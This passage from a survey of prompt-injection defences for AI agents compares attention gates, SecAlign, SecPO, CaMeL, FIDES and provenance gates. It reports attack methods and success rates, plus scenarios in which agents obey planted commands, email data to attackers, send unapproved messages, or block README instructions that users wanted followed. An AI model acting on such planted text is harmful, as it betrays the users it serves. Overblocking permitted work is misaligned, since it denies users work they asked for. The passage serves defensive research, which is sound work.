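Zhang and colleagues also tried two white-box attacks, in which the attacker uses the model's parameters to optimise the attack text. GCG succeeded 1.44% of the time against the full design, compared with 50.7% against the original Llama 3 8B. NeuExe succeeded 1.56% of the time against the full design, compared with 48.4% against the original. The version with the same training data but no markers or bias did nearly as well as the full design against GCG (3.2%) but much worse against NeuExe (19.7%).

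Zhang and colleagues argue that optimisation can't defeat the design because no wording changes a token's label. But the attacker doesn't need to change the label if a higher attention score can offset the bias. In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) built an attack that works on attention directly and found that three fine-tuning defences were less secure than claimed. Zhang and colleagues used two attacks, neither designed with the bias in mind, so the low success rates are fairly weak evidence about an attacker who knows how the defence works.

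### A gate for each attention head

*Heads of Security* (Shilov and colleagues, October 2026) avoids the labelling problem. In most of its tests, all text returned by a tool is labelled untrusted, so the labels don't distinguish useful facts from planted commands. The operator's instructions, the user's messages and the model's own output are labelled trusted. Role tags and similar tokens have a third label, "template".

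For WASP, a test of agents that browse websites, the researchers used a finer division. They trusted the buttons and other parts of a page that visitors can't alter, and distrusted anything a visitor could have written. Even with this division, a planted command had the same label as the ordinary comments around it.

Their defence gives each attention head its own table of attention gates. If the token drawing information has label c and token j has label cⱼ, the head computes:

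a = softmax( qKᵀ / √d + log σ(g[c, cⱼ]) )

The function σ converts each learned number g into a multiplier between 0 and 1. Only the ratios between multipliers matter, because the softmax step divides by the total. A head that multiplies trusted tokens by 0.2 and untrusted tokens by 0.8 therefore gives the untrusted ones a larger share of its attention than it would without the multipliers.

With three labels, each head has nine gates. Across the layers and heads of Llama-3.3-70B, that makes 80 × 64 × 9 = 46,080 trainable numbers, compared with 349 million for SecAlign on the same model. The gates all start with the same value and have no effect at first. Shilov and colleagues then train only the gates, using pairs of good and bad answers as in SecAlign. The untrusted part of the prompt contains both the planted instruction and the data the model needs, so hiding that part altogether would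 not work.

#### Why one setting for every head is not enough

Some attention heads copy text that appeared earlier in the prompt, and others help the model follow instructions. Earlier studies found that during a successful injection, certain heads shift their attention from the user's instruction to the planted one. If a designer could restrict only those heads, the model could still read the page.

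Shilov and colleagues tested this idea by replacing the learned gates in gpt-oss-20b with one fixed multiplier for all untrusted tokens. For two sets of agent tasks, the table shows the percentage of user tasks the model completed under attack and the attack success rate. The multipliers come from the settings the researchers report.

| Attention to untrusted tokens | AgentDojo, tasks | AgentDojo, attacks | AgentDyn, tasks | AgentDyn, attacks |
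|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 53.6 | 23.8 | 47.3 | 38.2 |
| × 0.24 in every head | 60.8 | 11.1 | 50.5 | 24.3 |
| × 0.095 in every head | 50.8 | 1.5 | 31.6 | 5.0 |
| × 0.036 in every head | 22.6 | under 0.4 | 2.7 | under 0.4 |
| Learned separately for each head | 59.6 | 1.1 | 38.8 | 0.9 |

A multiplier of 0.095, close to the 0.1 in the worked example, stopped most attacks but also prevented the model from completing many AgentDyn tasks. The learned gates stopped more attacks and let the model complete more tasks on both sets. This is a reason to doubt a design with one shared table, although Zhang and colleagues also retrained the rest of the model, which might compensate.

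#### Black-box attacks

The strongest black-box test used RL-Hammer, which trains a second language model to write injections. A black-box attacker sees only the target's responses, not its parameters. Shilov and colleagues trained several attackers, each against a different target, and tried them all on 100 new goals. The table gives the best attacker's percentage success rate against each version.

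| Model | No defence | SecAlign | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, medium reasoning effort | 97 | 85 | 10 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning effort | 100 | 82 | 36 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99 | 82 | 1 |

The gates did much better than SecAlign in all three cases. At medium effort, the small gated model's rate was also well below GPT-5.6 Luna's 36%.

The 10% is not an upper limit, however, because it came from an attacker trained against the SecAlign version. The attacker trained against the gated model at medium reasoning effort succeeded only 3% of the time on the new goals, probably because it succeeded in too few training attempts (3.2%) to learn much. At low effort, the attacker trained against the gated model succeeded in 40% of its training attempts and then reached the 36% in the table. An attacker with more early successes in training might therefore do considerably better against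 the model at medium effort.

#### White-box attacks

An attacker with access to the model's parameters can still defeat the gates, but needs more computing power. Shilov and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol develop variants of an existing optimisation attack against the gated gpt-oss-20b over 50 rounds. They then ran the best variant against each version of the model.

The gates roughly tripled the computation the attack needed to succeed on half of the items. On AgentDojo, it needed about 6 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per item with gates, and 2.2 to 2.3 × 10¹⁶ without a defence or with SecAlign. On InjecAgent, it needed 3 × 10¹⁶ with gates and less than 10¹⁶ in the other two cases. By the end of the budget, the attack had succeeded on 90% of the InjecAgent items with gates, 95% without a defence and 100% with SecAlign.

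Before GPT-5.6 Sol adapted it, the attack succeeded on only 2% of the InjecAgent items with gates, compared with 90% afterwards. Both versions optimised their text against the gated model with the same budget, and differed only in the optimisation method. A low success rate for a standard attack may therefore be weak evidence of resistance, and Zhang and colleagues' figures of 1.44% and 1.56% both come from standard attacks.

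On Llama-3.3-70B, the adapted attack took so much compute that the researchers ran it on only 20 items. It succeeded on 12 without a defence, 6 with SecAlign and 7 with gates. The two defences differed by only one item, so the gates did not repeat the large advantage they had against black-box attacks on this model. The adapted attack requires access to the model's parameters, which most attackers can't get for a commercial model but anyone can download for an open-weight one.

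### What the gates cost

The gates had little effect on ordinary questions, where the whole prompt was trusted. On questions from the exam set MMLU-Pro, with five examples in the prompt, Llama-3.3-70B scored 56.3% without a defence, 54.8% with gates and 16.1% with SecAlign. On grade-school maths problems with one worked example, the scores were 93.7%, 93.2% and 2.0%.

The SecAlign model often answered one of the example questions instead of the real one at the end. When the researchers put the examples into separate turns of a conversation, the model's MMLU-Pro score recovered to 54.0%. The pattern resembles the position bias that Li and colleagues found, which grew stronger over a series of five questions.

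The SecAlign model had related problems in conversations. In one conversation, Shilov and colleagues asked about Thai food, then asked how to prepare a dish named in an untrusted field, chocolate chip cookies. The model gave a recipe for pad thai. When the user next asked why it is a bad idea to give a mouse a cookie, the model replied "Now, let's get back to cooking" and continued with the noodles. Across 100 such conversations, the SecAlign model completed only 43% of the second-turn instructions when the untrusted text arrived in that turn. The gated model stayed close to the original model, which completed 97% to 100% throughout.

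The gates can't learn these shortcuts because each gate depends only on the trust labels of two tokens, so it can't encode a rule such as "ignore the last question". SecAlign was trained on the same kind of narrow data, but it can change millions of parameters that respond to wording and position. In this respect the gates are more like case endings than role tags are, because they treat an untrusted word the same way wherever it appears.

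#### The loss on AgentDyn

Results on agent tasks were less consistent. The next table shows them for Llama-3.3-70B. The task columns give the percentage of tasks completed without an attack, and the attack columns give the success rate of fixed injections.

| Test set | Tasks, no defence | Tasks, SecAlign | Tasks, gates | Attacks, no defence | Attacks, SecAlign | Attacks, gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
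| AgentDojo | 53.7 | 67.0 | 58.5 | 23.1 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| AgentDyn | 33.7 | 41.7 | 18.3 | 18.5 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| WASP | 66.5 | 62.7 | 62.2 | 7.6 | 2.4 | 1.4 |

With the gates, the model lost almost half of its ability to complete AgentDyn tasks, which involve shopping, GitHub and daily life. Some of these tasks require following instructions in outside text, and a strict separation of instructions from data would stop the model from completing them. But that can't easily explain the whole loss, because a model trained with SecAlign, which also teaches it to ignore such instructions, completed more AgentDyn tasks than the original model. The gates may also make it harder for the model to use ordinary information from its tools.

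Shilov and colleagues could trade some security for usefulness on gpt-oss-20b by changing how fast the gates learned. When not under attack, the original model completed 58.3% of AgentDyn tasks, the most secure version completed 41.7%, and a milder version completed 55.0%. Attacks succeeded 38.2% of the time against the original model, 0.9% against the most secure version, and 8.9% against the milder one.

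In an email test, the gates had a clear advantage. The user asked only for a summary, but the SecAlign version of Llama called the email-sending tool in about 30% of cases, often with invented recipients. Sometimes it used the attacker's address, which raised the attack success rate from 2.1% to 12.7%. With the gates, no attack succeeded, and the model covered the emails in its summary slightly more often than the original model did (82.4% against 80.2%). The model had to read entirely untrusted text in this test, so the results provide the evidence that was missing for Provenance-Aware Transformers.

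### What the gates change inside the model

Most heads learned to shift attention from untrusted tokens to trusted ones. In Llama-3.3-70B the largest shifts were in layers 15 to 40, with another group near the end of the model. In gpt-oss-20b they were spread more evenly across the layers.

Shilov and colleagues also applied Ye and colleagues' role probes to gpt-oss-20b. With the gates, the probe identified tool output much more accurately across the layers, and planted commands scored lower for Userness. Ye and colleagues had found that attacks with lower Userness succeed less often, so this result fits the idea that the gates reduce role confusion. But the tool text in the gated model also had the untrusted label, which changes how other tokens use it. The probe may partly be detecting that change rather than a better understanding of who wrote the text.

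A minority of heads learned to pay more attention to untrusted text. To find out why, the researchers used a test in which the model summarises emails and should warn the user about any planted instructions. They measured how often it obeyed an instruction to send an email and how often it gave a correct warning, first with all the gates and then with only some of them.

| Version of gpt-oss-20b | Obeyed the instruction | Warned the user |
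|---|---|---|
| No gates | 0.86% | 11.03% |
| Only gates that reduce attention to untrusted text | 0.31% | 3.60% |
| Only gates that increase it | 0.32% | 28.20% |
| All gates | 0.37% | 3.11% |

The complete defence reduced warnings from 11% to 3%. Without a warning, a user would get a clean summary and might never learn that someone had tried to hijack the assistant. The drop is a plausible side effect of the method, because a model that attends less to a planted command is less likely to mention it.

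The gates that increase attention instead raised the warning rate to 28%. They also made the model obey the injected commands less often, so attending closely to a command does not always make a model more likely to follow it. However, fewer than 1% of these attacks worked even without gates, so the test can't show whether those gates alone would protect the model against the stronger attacks.

### Other defences and attacks since

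As of early December 2026, no outside group appears to have published a replication of *Heads of Security* or a new attack on it, although Shilov and colleagues released their code and trained models. The method also depends on standard attention, because its gates multiply the separate weight computed for each earlier token. Some newer designs use linear attention, which doesn't compute those weights.

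In a related design, Yoon, Kim and Kim, in *Adaptive orthogonal role‐aware transformer for robust instruction alignment*, re-encode the tokens' vectors by role at every layer and add a role-dependent bias to attention. On Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the success rate of the BIPIA-text attacks from 13.6% to 2.1%. ASIDE, which only rotates the embeddings at the input, had reached 4.1% on the same model and test set. As with AIR, acting at every layer seems to help, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the bias from that of the re-encoding.

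Better fine-tuning is a more serious challenge to the gates. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) identifies two weaknesses in SecAlign. SecAlign's training objective keeps the model close to the original model's behaviour on prompts that contain an attack, although the original is vulnerable to those attacks. Its training attacks are also weak and fixed. SecPO instead keeps the model close to the original's behaviour on the same prompt without the attack, and trains it on injections that an automated attacker has optimised against the current model.

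They tested the result on Qwen3.6-27B with an adaptive attack that could make up to 800 attempts at each AgentDojo task. Attacks succeeded on 78.8% of tasks with the older SecAlign recipe and on 8.8% with the new one. The model showed no noticeable loss on nine tests of ordinary ability. It uses a separate role tag for untrusted data, without per-token markers or gates.

SecAlign is therefore no longer the best fine-tuned defence to compare the gates with, and their advantage over it may be weak evidence about fine-tuning in general. The two newer methods have not been tested against the same attack on the same model, so their attack success rates of 10% and 8.8% don't show which is stronger. The methods could also be combined. Shilov and colleagues trained their gates on the weak, fixed attacks that Chen and colleagues criticise, and nobody has yet reported the results of training gates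 on strong ones.

Stronger attacks will also be easier to produce. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), a study involving Google DeepMind, found that more capable models write more complex injections. It recommends combining several kinds of defence because hardening the model may not be enough.

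## What a source label cannot decide

Suppose an application labels every token with its true source, no attacker can change a label, and the model never carries out a request from tokens labeled untrusted. A command planted in a web page would then have no effect. Even with perfect labels, though, an agent could refuse requests in outside text that people want it to carry out, as they often do, or be misled by outside text that contains no command.

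### Installation steps in a README

A programmer asks a coding agent to install a project by following its README, a file that usually explains how to set up the software. The README came from outside, so all its tokens have the untrusted label. A model that applied the label would read the installation steps but not carry them out, even though the user asked it to.

*AgentDyn* (2026), which introduced the set of agent tasks of the same name, argues that most instructions in third-party content are harmless and useful, such as a checkout page's prompt to log in. Earlier test sets rarely contained such instructions, so they were poor tests of whether a defence also blocks instructions the user needs.

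If the application instead treated the README as trusted for this one task, it would also trust any line an attacker had added. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) considers an attacker who gets a coding agent to install the wrong package by altering only a project's documentation. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) presents a test set built from 500 real README files, with harmful instructions added to their setup sections. The added steps are in the same file as the genuine ones and have the same form.

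A finer label could record who wrote each line, since version control systems usually keep that information, but it might not help much. According to *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, projects often accept documentation changes automatically, so the harmful line could have the same approval as the rest.

### Case, mood and quotation

The README's installation steps are data if the user writes "Summarise the README" and instructions if the user writes "Follow the README". The source label is the same for both requests, but the README's authority changes with the verb, as a noun's case can.

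The label can't change in this way, because it depends only on the source, and the file came from the same place both times. Whether the agent should carry out a passage depends on more than that:

permitted = A(s, u, a)

Here, s is the source of the passage, u is the user's request, and a is the action in question. Fixing the label protects it from an attacker's wording but also prevents it from encoding what the user wants done with the text.

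Case doesn't show whether a sentence is a command, either. Languages often mark commands with mood, a property of the verb. In Latin, *Marcum videt* means "He sees Marcus" and *Marcum vide* means "Look at Marcus". The name has the same accusative ending in both, and only the verb form makes the second a command.

Even an imperative verb doesn't settle whether anyone should obey. If a friend says, "A man outside told me, 'Open the gate'", the friend is only reporting the imperative. People also make requests without imperatives. The statement "An automated reply would be fine" in an email invites such a reply. A filter that looked for imperatives would therefore stop the harmless quotation and miss the request in the email.

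An untrusted label works rather like quotation marks around all text from outside. The model can report what the text contains, including its commands, without obeying them. But a speaker can also adopt a quoted command. If a friend reports that someone said "Open the gate" and then adds "Do what he said", the listener now has a real order to open it. A user who writes "Follow the README" adopts the README's commands in the same way, and a model that never acts on quoted commands can't comply.

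### An email pasted into a message

A user receives an email from a stranger, pastes it into a chat and asks the assistant to draft a reply. The email and the request both arrive through the user's message box, so the application labels both as the user's text. A command in the email then has the user's authority, because the label records who submitted the text, not who wrote it.

Shilov and colleagues note that their labels can cover an untrusted span inside a user's message, but something still has to find that span. An interface could offer a separate box for quoted material. It could also distinguish pasted characters from typed ones, but people also paste instructions they wrote themselves. If the model had to infer from the wording where the untrusted span began, it would again depend on the cue the labels were supposed to replace.

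Labels for individual authors would solve this problem but not a related one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested assistants on 100 email threads in which a user's colleague made two requests. One was for an internal task the user had allowed, such as creating a ticket. The other was to message someone outside the organisation, which the user had not approved.

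GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of the threads, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user said that external messages needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. The test had no attacker. The same colleague made both requests in the same email, so an author label would be the same on both.

### How many trust levels?

Finer labels usually mean more levels of trust, but current systems have few. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) examined four common formats for sending requests to models and grouped their message types into three levels of authority, for the system, the user and tools.

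A model can't use a distinction that its labels leave out. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared training on five levels with training on three, which merged the top three into a single system block. The three-level model could not tell from the labels which of the original levels a passage in that block came from. It could still pick out the platform's safety rules, but only by recognising their wording.

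*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* gives each instruction its own priority, so one message can contain several levels. Its test set has 853 tasks with up to 12 levels. In the coding half, a model must write a working program. When rules about things like indentation or variable names conflict, it must follow the highest-ranked one, and it passes only if it does so for every conflict.

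The best of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the tasks. The researchers' checks of the test items suggest that at least 80% was achievable. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%, although OpenAI had reported more than 99% for GPT-5 on some tests with two levels. Reasoning helped some of the models, which date from early 2026. For example, GPT-5.4's score on the coding tasks rose from 15.5% without reasoning to 60.9% at high reasoning effort.

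More levels made the coding tasks harder even when the number of rules to satisfy stayed the same. Accuracy fell by 7 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model, between the versions with 6 and 12 levels. But the 6-level version contained no conflicts, so part of the drop comes from having conflicts at all. Changing each priority number by up to three, without altering the order, also changed whether a model passed or failed 4% to 17% of the coding tasks.

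The priorities in these tests were ordinary text in the prompt, and learned markers might work better. With 12 labels, each attention head would have 144 gates instead of nine. That comes to 737,280 numbers for Llama-3.3-70B, a tiny fraction of the model. Training data would be a bigger problem, because the model would need examples of conflicts between text with different labels, and 12 labels form 66 pairs.

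But adding levels to the ranking would never resolve the colleague's two requests, because a ranking gives each source the same position for every action. The user let the colleague create tickets but not write to outsiders, so permission depends on the action as well as the source.

### A summary of an untrusted page

When an assistant summarises an untrusted web page, the summary joins the conversation and counts as the model's own output in the next turn. Shilov and colleagues label such text as trusted, and Zhang and colleagues rank it above even the user's messages. A good summary may mention a command planted in the page, and the command would then gain a trusted label.

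The obvious remedy is to pass the page's label on to the summary. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, give a precise rule for this. Each item b has a set of source tags τ(b). If a model or program f produces something new from the items b₁ to bₙ, the result inherits every source that contributed to them:

Π(f(b₁, …, bₙ)) = ⋃ᵢ ( τ(bᵢ) ∪ Π(bᵢ) )

Π(b) is the set of sources that item b draws on. A summary that draws on a user's request and a web page has both in its set, and rewriting the summary removes neither.

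This rule prevents laundering, but the labels spread quickly. It is hard to tell which parts of a prompt influenced a particular sentence, so the safe assumption is that all of them did. Once the model has read one untrusted page, everything it writes after that counts as untrusted, including its choices of tools.

#### Hiding untrusted text from the planner

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) measures the drawbacks of this approach. The paper's simpler design labels the whole conversation as untrusted once any untrusted text enters it. A program outside the model then blocks consequential actions, such as payments.

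Their improved system, FIDES, keeps untrusted text out of the conversation. Suppose the user wants to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The planning model requests the emails but receives only a placeholder for their contents. It passes the placeholder to a second model, which has no tools, and gets back a placeholder for the summary. It then sends that summary to the colleague. The planning model never reads the emails, so they can't influence its decision to send a message or its choice of recipient.

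Some tasks depend on what the emails contain, such as adding a meeting to the calendar if someone has asked for one. FIDES can restrict the second model to answering yes or no or choosing from a fixed list. A choice among k options carries at most log₂ k bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, which is too little to hold a command.

The next table gives the percentage of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o agents completed with no attack. FIDES did not use the restricted answers in this test.

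| Type of task | No protection | Whole conversation labelled | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against the unprotected agent and none with either design. FIDES recovered some of the lost usefulness, except on travel tasks, where the rules allowed most tools even after the agent had read untrusted text. FIDES's average lead over the simpler design grew from 8 points to 16 with OpenAI's o1, a stronger model.

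Many of the remaining failures were by design. Several banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES blocked the resulting payments. These tasks have the same structure as the README example, so a system that enforces labels strictly will block them however good the model becomes.

#### Writing the plan first

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) separates planning from reading more completely. One model sees only the user's request and writes a Python program for the whole task. A second model reads outside text but can't use tools. As the program runs, CaMeL tracks where each value came from and checks every tool call against a policy. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections in AgentDojo.

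*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on 112 tasks from industrial equipment management, in which one agent divides the work among four others. CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the program was already fixed when the agent discovered it needed an extra step.

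CaMeL can still lose a label when one agent passes work to another. In one test, a user asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of some job applications. The database containing the applications also held a planted request. The coordinator's planning model never received this request, but the coordinator's program put the summary into a message to another agent, which treated the message as instructions from its user. Although each agent was running CaMeL correctly, that agent sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to the attacker.

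Peters-Gill and colleagues solved this by having agents send instructions and outside data separately. The software rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the separate channels. The change lowered usefulness on the equipment tasks by about three more points. However, the test used a fixed set of attacks, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL.

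#### Labels that last for weeks

Some agents run continuously and keep notes between conversations, so source labels also have to be saved with the notes. Maloyan and Namiot describe an agent that reads an email recommending a daily health check for the computer and saves a note about it. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from the email. The agent schedules a job that contacts the attacker's server every day.

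To see whether a warning would help, they gave a model the note, the owner's request and the security notice that one such agent places around outside text. The model scheduled the attacker's job in 19 of 20 trials. This is understandable, because the owner had asked for the health check but had never seen the address.

Their provenance gate is a program outside the model. It allows a consequential action a under this rule:

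allow(a) if every source in Π(a) is trusted, or the owner has approved exactly this action

The note keeps the email's tag, so the gate stops the job and can ask the owner. An approval covers one action, including its destination, and works only once. This handles the health check better than a ban would, because an owner who recognises the address can still approve it. Maloyan and Namiot have built the gate for part of one agent but have not measured how often it would interrupt ordinary work. Owners who see too many requests may start approving them without reading them.

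### A false price

A user asks an agent to order 40 chairs from the cheaper of two suppliers. One supplier's page lists a falsely low price, so the agent orders from that supplier. The page contained no command, every token had the correct label, and the agent used the price as data, as the user wanted.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes attacks on an agent's control flow, which make it do a different task, from attacks on its data flow, which feed it wrong answers while it does the right task. Trust markers defend against the first kind. Lowering the page's trust level wouldn't help against the second kind here, because both prices come from outside and the agent has to compare them. Evidentials have the same limit. The Tuyuca hearsay suffix marks a claim as second-hand, but the listener still has to decide whether to believe it.

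The systems outside the model have the same gap. A CaMeL program for this task would order from the first supplier if its price is lower and otherwise from the second. Outside text can't add a step to the program, but it can determine which order the agent places. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, and their definition of security permits it. In FIDES, a single false bit would have the same effect. Costa and colleagues' count of zero successful injections also excludes attacks that only changed the wording of a text, without changing the agent's actions or leaking anything.

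A stricter policy could require trusted values for every argument of a purchase, but then the agent couldn't act on any price it found online. The alternative is to check the claim, for example by looking it up elsewhere or asking the user to confirm the order.

### Whether authorisation depends on context

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make a general argument from cases like these. In one of their examples, an email asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The agent should pay only if the approval is real. If the agent ignores every such claim, it will refuse legitimate refunds, and if it believes them all, it will pay fraudulent ones.

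Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base their account on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. The theory holds that whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on its sender, its receiver, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions for sharing it. They apply these five factors to an agent's actions, but a source label identifies at most the sender.

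Their proof concerns two situations that look identical to the agent. In one the approval is real, and in the other an attacker has made it up. The agent has the same information in both, so it must pay with the same probability p in both. Its two error rates then always add up to one:

P(pays the false claim) + P(refuses the real claim) = p + (1 − p) = 1

An agent that pays 10% of the time pays 10% of the false claims and refuses 90% of the real ones. No policy can bring both error rates below 50%.

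The proof is sound, but it applies only if the agent can't tell the two situations apart. An agent that can look up the approval in the company's records can tell them apart, so the proof doesn't establish that agents will always be vulnerable. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge this, but they expect unverifiable claims to become more common as agents take on more work unsupervised, which is a prediction about how people will use agents.

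#### When a fixed boundary still helps

Their experiments partly support using a trust marker. In one, an attacking model wrote emails to an assistant whose user had not authorised it to send anything. The attacks succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 0.67% for ordinary emails making similar claims. In most of the successful attacks, the assistant mistook the sender's claims for the user's permission. A label on each token would have shown that those words came from the email, and a model that respected the label would have sent nothing.

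A larger test, with 4,200 pairs of business emails, points the same way. One email in each pair claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply. When the user had asked only for tasks such as a summary, Llama-3.3-70B replied to 54% of the emails that claimed permission and 50% of those that didn't. The SecAlign version did worse, at 88% and 85%. The agent should not have replied to any of the emails, so it didn't need to judge whether the claim was true.

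Shilov and colleagues defend their attention gates as a hard boundary for content that the user wants the model only to read, such as a web page to summarise or a document to extract facts from. They regard contextual integrity as a complement. In these tasks, nothing the page claims can give its commands authority, so a fixed rule against following them is always right. A false price on the page can still make the answer inaccurate, but it does no further harm until somebody acts on it.

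The boundary helps less once a user delegates decisions, such as by asking an agent to handle a colleague's routine requests. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this with 300 conversations in which the colleague asked for something outside the agreed scope. Three models complied 30% to 36% of the time when this request came first. After a series of legitimate requests, the rates fell to 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about 24% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4. The colleague's label was the same throughout, and the models improved because the earlier requests provided more evidence of what the user had meant to allow.
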